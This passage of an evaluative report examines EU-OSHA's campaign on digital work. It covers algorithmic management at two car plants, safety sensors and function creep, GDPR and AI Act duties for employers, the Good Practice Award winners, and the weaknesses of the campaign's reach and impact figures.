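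The Belgian plant finishes a car about every 60 seconds. Planning software divides each job into movements, such as taking a step or picking up a part, and times them in units of 36 milliseconds. Workers log in at each workstation, connected tools record their performance, and some workers receive their next task through a light or a voice in a headset. The software calculates the workload for a hypothetical average operator, so the same pace is harder for some people than for others. Management can also set a workstation's load above 100% of capacity.

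Assembly workers there had almost no control over the order or timing of their movements, and little time to talk to colleagues. A logistics worker reported hearing the headset's voice after hours and sleeping badly when new to the job. A team leader had taken so much stress home from a previous workstation that they had trouble sleeping. Yet most operators interviewed reported no stress symptoms outside work, and they welcomed the data as an objective measure of their performance.

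At the Italian company, operators log in and see their assignment, the protective equipment they need and any problems from the previous shift. The production manager still decides who does what. The company introduced the technology gradually, tested it on the line with the operators and used their suggestions when it designed the interface. It also pays workers a lump sum for every improvement of theirs it adopts, and doubles the sum if the idea concerns safety or health.

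The Italian operators reported less stress, partly because the system reminds them of each step and they no longer have to cross the plant to ask for help. However, work became faster there too, and some interviewees worried that relying on the system would weaken their memory. The company added a daily break to give operators more rest and social contact, since they spend most of their shift alone in closed work cells.

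Formal representation doesn't explain the difference. The Belgian company has trade unions, which management informs and consults before it introduces new technology. The Italian company has no union, only two elected representatives, but its workers could influence how the system worked. If participation matters, consulting a union about a finished product may not be enough.

Two cases are enough to show that similar software doesn't always lead to the same working conditions, and that harm isn't inevitable. But these two differed in too many other ways to show that worker participation was the cause. The Italian workers had been with their company for 15 years on average, while about 20 people left the Belgian plant every week. Involving 49 people is also far easier than involving 7,000 on a line that cannot stop. The Italian company may even have been able to involve its staff because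 they tended to stay, rather than the other way around.

The interviews are also limited because the researchers spoke to only three operators at each company, and in Belgium the operators who coped worst may have been on sick leave or already left. The Belgian manufacturer's group has other plants, where workers accept the use of data to differing degrees. A much better test would be to involve workers in redesigning the software at some of these plants and to measure stress at all of them before and after.

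Oscar Molina of the Autonomous University of Barcelona went further at the summit, calling participation "a decisive factor" for safety and health under such systems. He drew on a wider literature and on cases from Denmark, Germany and Spain. The automotive comparison is consistent with that view but too small to establish it.

### Safety sensors and function creep

Smart digital systems collect and analyse data to detect or prevent safety and health risks. Proactive systems, such as a helmet sensor that warns of gas, are designed to prevent harm. Reactive systems respond after something has gone wrong, for example by calling for help when a lone worker falls or by supplying data for an accident investigation. In OSH Pulse 2025, 18% of workers said their organisation used digital technology to monitor noise, dust, gases or similar hazards, and 7% said such technology was used to monitor their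 heart rate, blood pressure or posture.

Sensors can reveal risks that a person would struggle to measure. Servizi Italia, an industrial laundry company described in EU-OSHA's guide, fitted workers with motion sensors to study how they lifted bags and sorted washing. It shared the results with the workers' safety representatives and the company doctor, then changed equipment, work organisation and training to reduce strain on shoulders, hands and wrists.

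Sensors can also be wrong, and workers who rely on a faulty one may take more risks than they would without it. A more difficult problem is function creep, in which data collected for safety are gradually used for another purpose. Hilde Færevik of Innovation Norway, a state development agency, warned in Bilbao that monitoring can shift from safety to punishment.

One of EU-OSHA's case studies concerns wrist-worn devices that warn workers about excessive vibration from tools, which can damage the nerves and blood vessels of the hand. To estimate exposure, the device must measure how long the tool has been running, which also shows how long the worker has been using it. A supervisor who checks these figures to rotate staff might notice that one person drills for three hours a day and another for two, and ask the second person why. Workers who expect that question may leave the device in a locker,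 or they may keep drilling to look busy and so increase their exposure to vibration.

EU-OSHA proposed that employers consider possible harm from the design stage, keep the data secure, and be open about who owns the data, who can see it and how it will be used. It also proposed that they follow the human-in-command principle and involve workers throughout. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't explicitly ban using safety data to judge performance, so an employer could openly announce that use and still meet the transparency requirement.

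Limiting the data at the source is a stronger protection, because supervisors then have no personal records to misuse. Moritz Schneider of the German Social Accident Insurance presented a project that uses wearable sensors to detect near-falls. The project aims to give safety specialists a map of dangerous places instead of a record of individual workers. The vibration device could similarly alert only its wearer and send the employer totals for each tool.

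### Data protection law and the AI Act

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right applies whether the system uses written rules or a trained model. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

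Dismissal would count as a significant effect under Article 22 of the GDPR, but an unpopular Saturday shift probably would not. The article applies to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, but it may still apply when a manager routinely approves what the system produces. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency Schufa that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another company relies heavily on it.

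The AI Act has banned AI systems that infer workers' emotions since 2 February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons. Stefania Marassi of The Hague University of Applied Sciences told the summit that the exception is narrow and that the ban affects some wellness and stress-monitoring tools. This makes part of the campaign guide outdated, since in 2023 it presented wearables that detect stress as a way to prevent accidents. The ban does not cover detecting fatigue, because the Act treats fatigue as a physical state, not an emotion.

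The Act also classes AI as high-risk if employers use it to monitor and evaluate workers, or to allocate tasks based on their behaviour or personal traits. The supermarket's model would probably count as high-risk because it ranks cashiers by speed. A model that considered only expected sales and staff availability might not, and a simple rule written entirely by people would generally fall outside the Act.

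Martín and colleagues list the duties of an employer that uses a high-risk system. Before using the system at work, the employer must inform the affected workers and their representatives. It must follow the supplier's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. If the system presents a risk, the employer must suspend it. Martín and colleagues also include an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights among these duties, but the Act requires this mainly of public bodies and private providers of public services, so an ordinary supermarket would be exempt.

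Under the Act's original text, these high-risk duties apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for employment systems, so employers need to check which timetable is in force. A delay would not affect the ban on emotion recognition, the GDPR or the general duty to assess risks.

### Transparency and the power to object

Many of these rules rely on telling workers what a system does. Jovana Karanovic, founder of Reshaping Work, argued in Bilbao that this is not enough, because what matters is who has "the practical power" to understand, check and contest an algorithm's decisions. A cashier may be told exactly why the software keeps assigning them Saturday shifts and still have to work them. Karanovic also doubted that workers' consent to data collection means much when their livelihood depends on giving it.

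Some evidence supports this view. Martín and colleagues describe a survey of 962 gig workers in which those who felt more exposed to pay set by algorithms reported more stress from time pressure. Greater transparency did not change this relationship. But the respondents were mainly American, and explanations can still help people find errors.

Participation rights give workers a way to use information to influence decisions. According to EU-OSHA's summary, Molina distinguished protective standards, which give individuals rights and safeguards, from participatory standards, which strengthen workers' collective say. He classed the GDPR, the AI Act and the OSH Framework Directive as mainly protective. The directive requires employers to consult workers, but employers can still go ahead if workers object.

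National law can go further. In Germany, an employer needs the agreement of the works council, which employees elect to represent them, before introducing technology that can monitor their behaviour or performance. A works council at the supermarket could refuse to let the software rank cashiers by speed, or agree only if nobody works more than two Saturdays a month. It could also hire an expert to examine the model, which few cashiers could do alone.

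This answers Karanovic's objection only where such a body exists and understands the system. Molina named lack of awareness, technical complexity and unequal power as obstacles, especially in small firms and platform work. A German workplace has a works council only if its employees elect one, and many small workplaces have none.

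## The Good Practice Awards and the evidence of the campaign's reach

EU-OSHA held a competition, the Healthy Workplaces Good Practice Awards, to find employers willing to follow the campaign's advice and to publicise what they had done. The awards have accompanied its campaigns since 2000. The winning projects show what a few employers achieved with digital technology. EU-OSHA's evidence of the campaign's reach consists of counts of visits, events and participants, and surveys of its partners.

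### How the juries chose

The competition had a national and a European stage. Under the rules in EU-OSHA's *Healthy Workplaces Good Practice Awards Competition 2023-25 Selection Procedure*, each focal point collected examples in its country and judged them with employers' and workers' representatives. Each focal point could send two entries to the European stage, normally one from an organisation with fewer than 100 employees and one from a larger organisation. The European jury had one member each for governments, employers, workers and the Commission. Óscar Molina, an independent academic, chaired it.

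Under EU-OSHA's call for entries, *Good Practice Awards*, entrants had to show a holistic approach to safety and health, real improvements, and the involvement of workers and their representatives. They also had to put collective measures, which protect everyone at risk as a guard rail on a roof does, before individual ones such as a harness. The jury looked for commitment from senior management and for lasting projects that other workplaces could copy. EU-OSHA excluded products developed for sale.

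The jury worked mainly from an application form of at most 9,000 characters and the national jury's assessment. The procedure doesn't include a workplace visit, so the jury could judge a project's design more easily than the truth of its reported results.

The jury received 34 entries from 21 countries, gave awards to six and commended eleven, according to the official booklet, EU-OSHA's *Healthy Workplaces Good Practice Awards 2023-2025* (2025). Half of the entries received an award or a commendation, and at least six EU member states had no entry at the European stage. The eleven commendations went to more than eleven organisations because the official list, EU-OSHA's *Good Practice Awards competition 2025* (2025), names two organisations for each of two projects.

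Three of the six winners had fewer than 100 employees, but one of them, Eni Cyprus, belongs to a multinational energy group. EU-OSHA has changed the format for later competitions, and focal points now choose one winner per country, according to its *Healthy Workplaces Good Practice Awards* page.

### A robot for unloading whiskey barrels

Irish Distillers' Midleton Distillery, which has more than 240 workers, receives empty barrels in shipping containers that hold up to 208 of them, stacked three high. Two operators used to unload them by hand. They couldn't stand upright inside the container, so they had to drop 60 kg barrels from the top layer or walk bent over on top of the bottom row. They risked injuring their backs, being crushed by a falling barrel and breathing in dust. The company rotated the operators, reduced the stacks from three barrels high to two, and added protective equipment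 and training, but accidents continued.

In 2017 the distillery approached the automation firm Pilz. No suitable machine existed, so a team that included the operators developed a mobile robot with an AI vision system to handle barrels of different sizes and positions. Light curtains and floor scanners stop the robot if someone enters its zone, and operators control it from a secure area. The project fits the jury's criteria well because it takes people out of the container instead of training them to lift more carefully.

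The company reports a 100% reduction in accidents. EU-OSHA writes in the booklet that the robot became fully operational in summer 2024, but gives January 2024 as the start in its summit summary. The robot had run for at most 16 months when the agency announced the winners in May 2025. The company doesn't state how many accidents happened before. If there were only one or two a year, a year without any could be luck. The change in the job itself is better evidence, because workers are no longer in the container, where a falling barrel could hit them.

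The robot also saves money because it can unload barrels stacked three high, while other solutions would have required stacks of two. The company estimates that the higher stacks cut the number of containers by 463 and save €1.38 million a year. A small distillery that receives a few containers a year would save far less. The company calls the robot's cost "significant" but gives no figure.

### Heat protection on building sites in Navarre

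Jacar Montajes, a Spanish construction company with 70 workers, restores façades and waterproofs buildings. In summer, its 52 site workers wear helmets and harnesses and carry heavy loads, often in front of pale walls that reflect the sun. About 30% of the workforce are over 50 and have health conditions such as obesity or heart problems.

From 2022 the company gradually introduced measures against heatstroke. A committee of worker and company representatives meets every Friday to check the regional government's heat warnings for the following week and plan the work around them. In July and August, work starts at six in the morning instead of eight and ends at two in the afternoon. The company installed air conditioning and cold water in the site huts, issued white cotton shirts and trained everyone to recognise symptoms. Each site worker wears a wristband that detects a rise in body temperature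 and warns the wearer to stop and go to the hut.

The company recorded no heatstroke in 2023 or 2024, and it says the wristbands helped it prevent two cases. It gives no number of cases for earlier years, and nobody can know whether the two workers would have become seriously ill. The earlier hours and the cool huts may also account for most of any reduction in heatstroke. That would make the project easier to copy, because a firm that can't afford wristbands can still start work at six. But EU-OSHA overstates the result in the booklet when it writes that extreme temperatures "are no longer a risk" there.

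The booklet also doesn't mention any limits on who can see the wristbands' health data. The call for entries had asked how the employer considered safety and health risks, from the system's design to its use, and a health monitor that a supervisor can read is one of those risks.

### The other four winners

Eni Cyprus, which explores for gas offshore, developed an app with safety checklists that supervisors can use offline on a rig, and it analyses the answers for early signs of danger. The Greek telecoms company OTE uses drones to inspect mobile phone masts so technicians climb less often, and also provides virtual reality training, counselling and online exercise classes. The Italian winery Perla del Garda fitted two tractors with an AI system that steers between the vines and warns of obstacles, so drivers can watch the tools behind them. Amarsul, a Portuguese waste company, gave workers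 wearable devices that call for help if they fall or stop moving, and that can automatically stop a conveyor belt.

### Few projects on the risks of digital management

Of the 17 recognised projects, 14 use technology to make work safer. They either tackle familiar hazards, such as heavy loads, falls and collisions, or digitise inspections, training and medical records. The call for entries allowed projects "relying on" digital tools, but the stated aim of the awards was to highlight organisations that prevent the risks of introducing digital systems, and only three projects come close to that aim.

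The first is a health programme for staff at the Czech police's national operations centre, who work 24-hour rotating shifts at screens. It offers eye training, exercise, nutrition advice and stress coaching, which help individuals cope but do not change their shifts or screen hours. Although the jury preferred collective measures, it commended the programme. OTE's winning entry had a similar weakness, since its activities included yoga and a webinar on organ donation.

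The German packaging machine maker Focke & Co. and its partner Stubbe dealt with workers' worries about AI. Their system helps employees judge whether milling tools are worn, a task so tiring that people can do it well for only 1.75 hours a day. Before introducing it, the company opened a "KI_Café" (KI means AI), where employees could test the system and raise concerns directly with its developers. The project cost about €500,000 and should save €30,000 a year, so the savings alone would take almost 17 years to cover the cost. An employer would need to value the relief for staff, or the experience with AI, to consider the project worthwhile.

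The food delivery company Thuisbezorgd.nl was the only platform among the 17. It employs its more than 5,000 couriers in the Netherlands, so it avoids the main legal problem of platform work. The company made helmets compulsory, pays couriers for the time they spend on safety training and is introducing digital bicycle checks. These measures address traffic accidents, but not how the app assigns deliveries or how much pressure it puts on couriers.

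None of the 17 recognised projects was mainly about remote work or about reducing the harm from software that assigns, times or evaluates work, so two of the campaign's five priority areas were missing. Some of the 17 entries that received no recognition may have covered these areas, but employers may also have been reluctant to submit such projects. A company that enters a project to make its monitoring less intrusive has to admit that the old monitoring harmed people, which a company presenting a new robot does not have to do.

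Some of the safety projects also make closer management of workers possible. The Belgian-based glass producer AGC tested AI on its existing surveillance cameras to detect dangerous unloading. At Perla del Garda, the tractor system also provides "important information for work organisation and worker employment", which EU-OSHA lists as an achievement. There is no sign that either company used the data against its staff. But when safety equipment also informs staffing decisions, there is an obvious risk of function creep, and EU-OSHA could have required a safeguard as a condition of the award.

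### Results reported by the winners themselves

Several organisations report large improvements, though it's hard to tell how much of each came from the technology.

| Organisation | Reported result | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| GSV, Danish equipment rental | Accidents down by over 85% since 2019 | New training, a safety group and an app arrived together |
| Gonvauto Iberia, car industry supplier | Accident frequency index down from 17.1 in 2021 to 5.4 in 2024 | Many apps and workshops introduced together |
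| Intel, Ireland | First aid injuries down by 50% and serious injuries by 30% in a year | Compares only two years |
| Thuisbezorgd.nl | Lost time due to injury down by 34% in 2024 | No figure for hours or deliveries |
| Amarsul | 230 fewer days of sick leave | No period or earlier total |

The organisations reported all these figures themselves. Companies with poor results had little reason to enter, and companies often act after an unusually bad year, when accidents would probably have fallen anyway. The decline at GSV is large and has lasted for several years, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but a firm that copied only GSV's app shouldn't expect the same result.

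The Czech programme made the most serious attempt to test whether it worked. It measured 25 participants before and after, and compared them with five people who did not take part. The participants improved, while the others stayed the same or got worse. But five people are too few for a reliable comparison. The organisers also selected the participants, who may have been more motivated or had more room to improve.

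Most of the winning projects also can't be credited to the campaign, because they began before it. Irish Distillers started work on its robot in 2017, Eni Cyprus began with a spreadsheet in 2019, OTE has offered its online exercise platform since 2021, and Jacar introduced its first heat measures in 2022. The campaign's contribution was to publicise this work, so its success would depend on how many other employers copied the projects. Jacar says many companies have contacted it, and other distilleries have shown interest in the robot, but nobody has reported how many acted on what they learned.

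### What the reach figures count

EU-OSHA published most of its totals in June 2026, in its *Consolidated Annual Activity Report 2025*. The agency's director had already given two rounder numbers at the Bilbao summit.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| More than 410,000 website visits | Each visit to the campaign site, including repeat visits by the same person |
| More than 14 million social media impressions | Each time a post appeared on a screen, whether or not anyone read it |
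| Over 16,000 newsletter subscribers | Addresses on the mailing list |
| About 4,100 activities | Events, training, media coverage, online actions and national initiatives by stakeholders |
| More than 900 events, around 40,000 people | Events and people engaged, as announced at the summit |
| 146 FAST events, 36,733 participants | Events that EU-OSHA funded through focal points, on all its projects |

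These numbers cannot be meaningfully added together, because they count different things and overlap. A safety officer who subscribes to the newsletter, visits the website ten times and attends a seminar would appear in at least three rows. The 4,100 activities include events, so many of the 900 events are probably counted twice.

The numbers of participants are also hard to reconcile. If the 900 events included all the FAST events, and the 40,000 people included all the FAST participants, the remaining 750 or so events would have attracted about four people each, so EU-OSHA must have counted events or participants differently. Spain reported more than 60 activities, but the total of 4,100 across about 30 countries averages more than 130 each. These two counts probably used different definitions, since Spain took part early and visibly and is unlikely to have been much less active than most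 countries.

Even if every website visit had come from a different worker, the site would have reached only about 0.2% of the EU's roughly 200 million workers in two years.

But EU-OSHA works through intermediaries and never expected most workers to visit its website. One visit by a labour inspector who then advises 200 firms may matter more than 200 visits by people who look at the home page and leave, so the campaign should not be judged by its web traffic. The most important figures, such as how many firms the inspector advised and how many of them changed something, are missing from EU-OSHA's totals.

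EU-OSHA's closest measure of action in workplaces is the number of risk assessments carried out with OiRA, its online tool. According to the agency, users carried out over 114,000 new assessments in 2025. This figure is more useful than impressions because employers have a duty to assess risks. However, it covers all kinds of risk, and some people use OiRA for training and education.

### Satisfied partners

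Among the official campaign partners, 96% rated the topic as very or quite relevant to their organisations and networks. Focal points overwhelmingly agreed that it was relevant, most respondents called the campaign effective in raising awareness, and media partners were satisfied with its results and visibility. EU-OSHA also reports preliminary feedback that the campaign reduced the need for separate national campaigns in some cases, which would save resources for a small national authority.

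The survey covered only focal points, official partners and media partners, all of whom already took part in the campaign. Companies became official partners because they cared about the topic, so they could be expected to find it relevant. A campaign on a relevant topic can also be ineffective. Responses from people outside the campaign, such as small builders who had never heard of EU-OSHA, would better show whether the message had reached them.

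EU-OSHA acknowledges that its survey samples "may not always fully align with the primary audiences" to explain why two of its other activities scored only 73% for usefulness and 69% for relevance. But the same problem affects the high scores. The 80% score for impact on workplace practice in EU-OSHA's *2025 Key performance indicators* (2026) comes from surveys of stakeholders, not observations in workplaces. Some of the indicators also rely on a 2024 survey of the agency's own management board and focal points, well before the campaign ended.

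### Evaluations by outsiders

An independent evaluation could ask employers directly. EU-OSHA's policy is to evaluate projects when they finish or reach a major milestone, and it hired the Institute for Employment Studies, a British research centre, to evaluate its 2012–13 campaign on cooperation between managers and workers. *Ex-post evaluation of the Healthy Workplaces Campaign 2012-2013* (Broughton, Ledermaier and Hinks, 2014) appeared about a year after that campaign ended. No comparable study of the digital campaign seems to have been published yet, but on the same timetable it would only be due around now.

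A Commission evaluation from September 2024 covered EU-OSHA and three other agencies that work on employment and training. According to EU-OSHA, the evaluation was positive. The Commission found that the agency strongly supported EU policy and had gained a larger role since the pandemic, and that OiRA had improved the agency's ability to get practical help to workplaces, especially small ones. The evaluation can't show whether the campaign worked, because it came less than a year into the campaign and looked at the agency as a whole.

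EU-OSHA began a project to strengthen its outreach in member states, and its board adopted an action plan for this in December 2025, the month the campaign ended. The agency also fell slightly short of its 2025 target for outreach capacity. Both suggest that it still has difficulty getting its material to national audiences, which the campaign depended on.

### Risk assessments for home workplaces

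The best available sign of change comes from the workplace survey ESENER, in which the share of workplaces reporting risk assessments that cover home workplaces rose from 3% in 2019 to 8% in 2024. According to EU-OSHA, its executive director, William Cockburn, told the Bilbao summit that more organisations were including telework and digital technology in their assessments, and said, "We can take encouragement from that."

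The increase is encouraging, but the pandemic is a much stronger explanation for it than the campaign. Millions of people began working from home between the two surveys, and many continued, so more employers had home workplaces to assess. The share could have risen even if employers with home workers had become no more careful. A better measure would include only workplaces with home workers.

The timing of the figures also makes them unsuitable for testing the campaign's effect. The 2024 survey ran from May to October, when the campaign had been running for 7 to 12 months and had more than a year to go. The earlier figure dates from four years before the launch, so most of the increase may have happened before the campaign began. And because the campaign ran across the whole EU, there is no comparison group of member states without it.

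EU-OSHA could gather better evidence in its next planned surveys, OSH Pulse in 2027 and ESENER in 2029. Answers to the questions on digitalisation that it added to ESENER in 2024 can serve as a baseline. If the agency also asked employers whether they had seen or used the campaign's material, it could compare those who had with similar firms that had not. Careful employers are more likely to look for such material, so the comparison would need to account for how well each firm managed safety beforehand.
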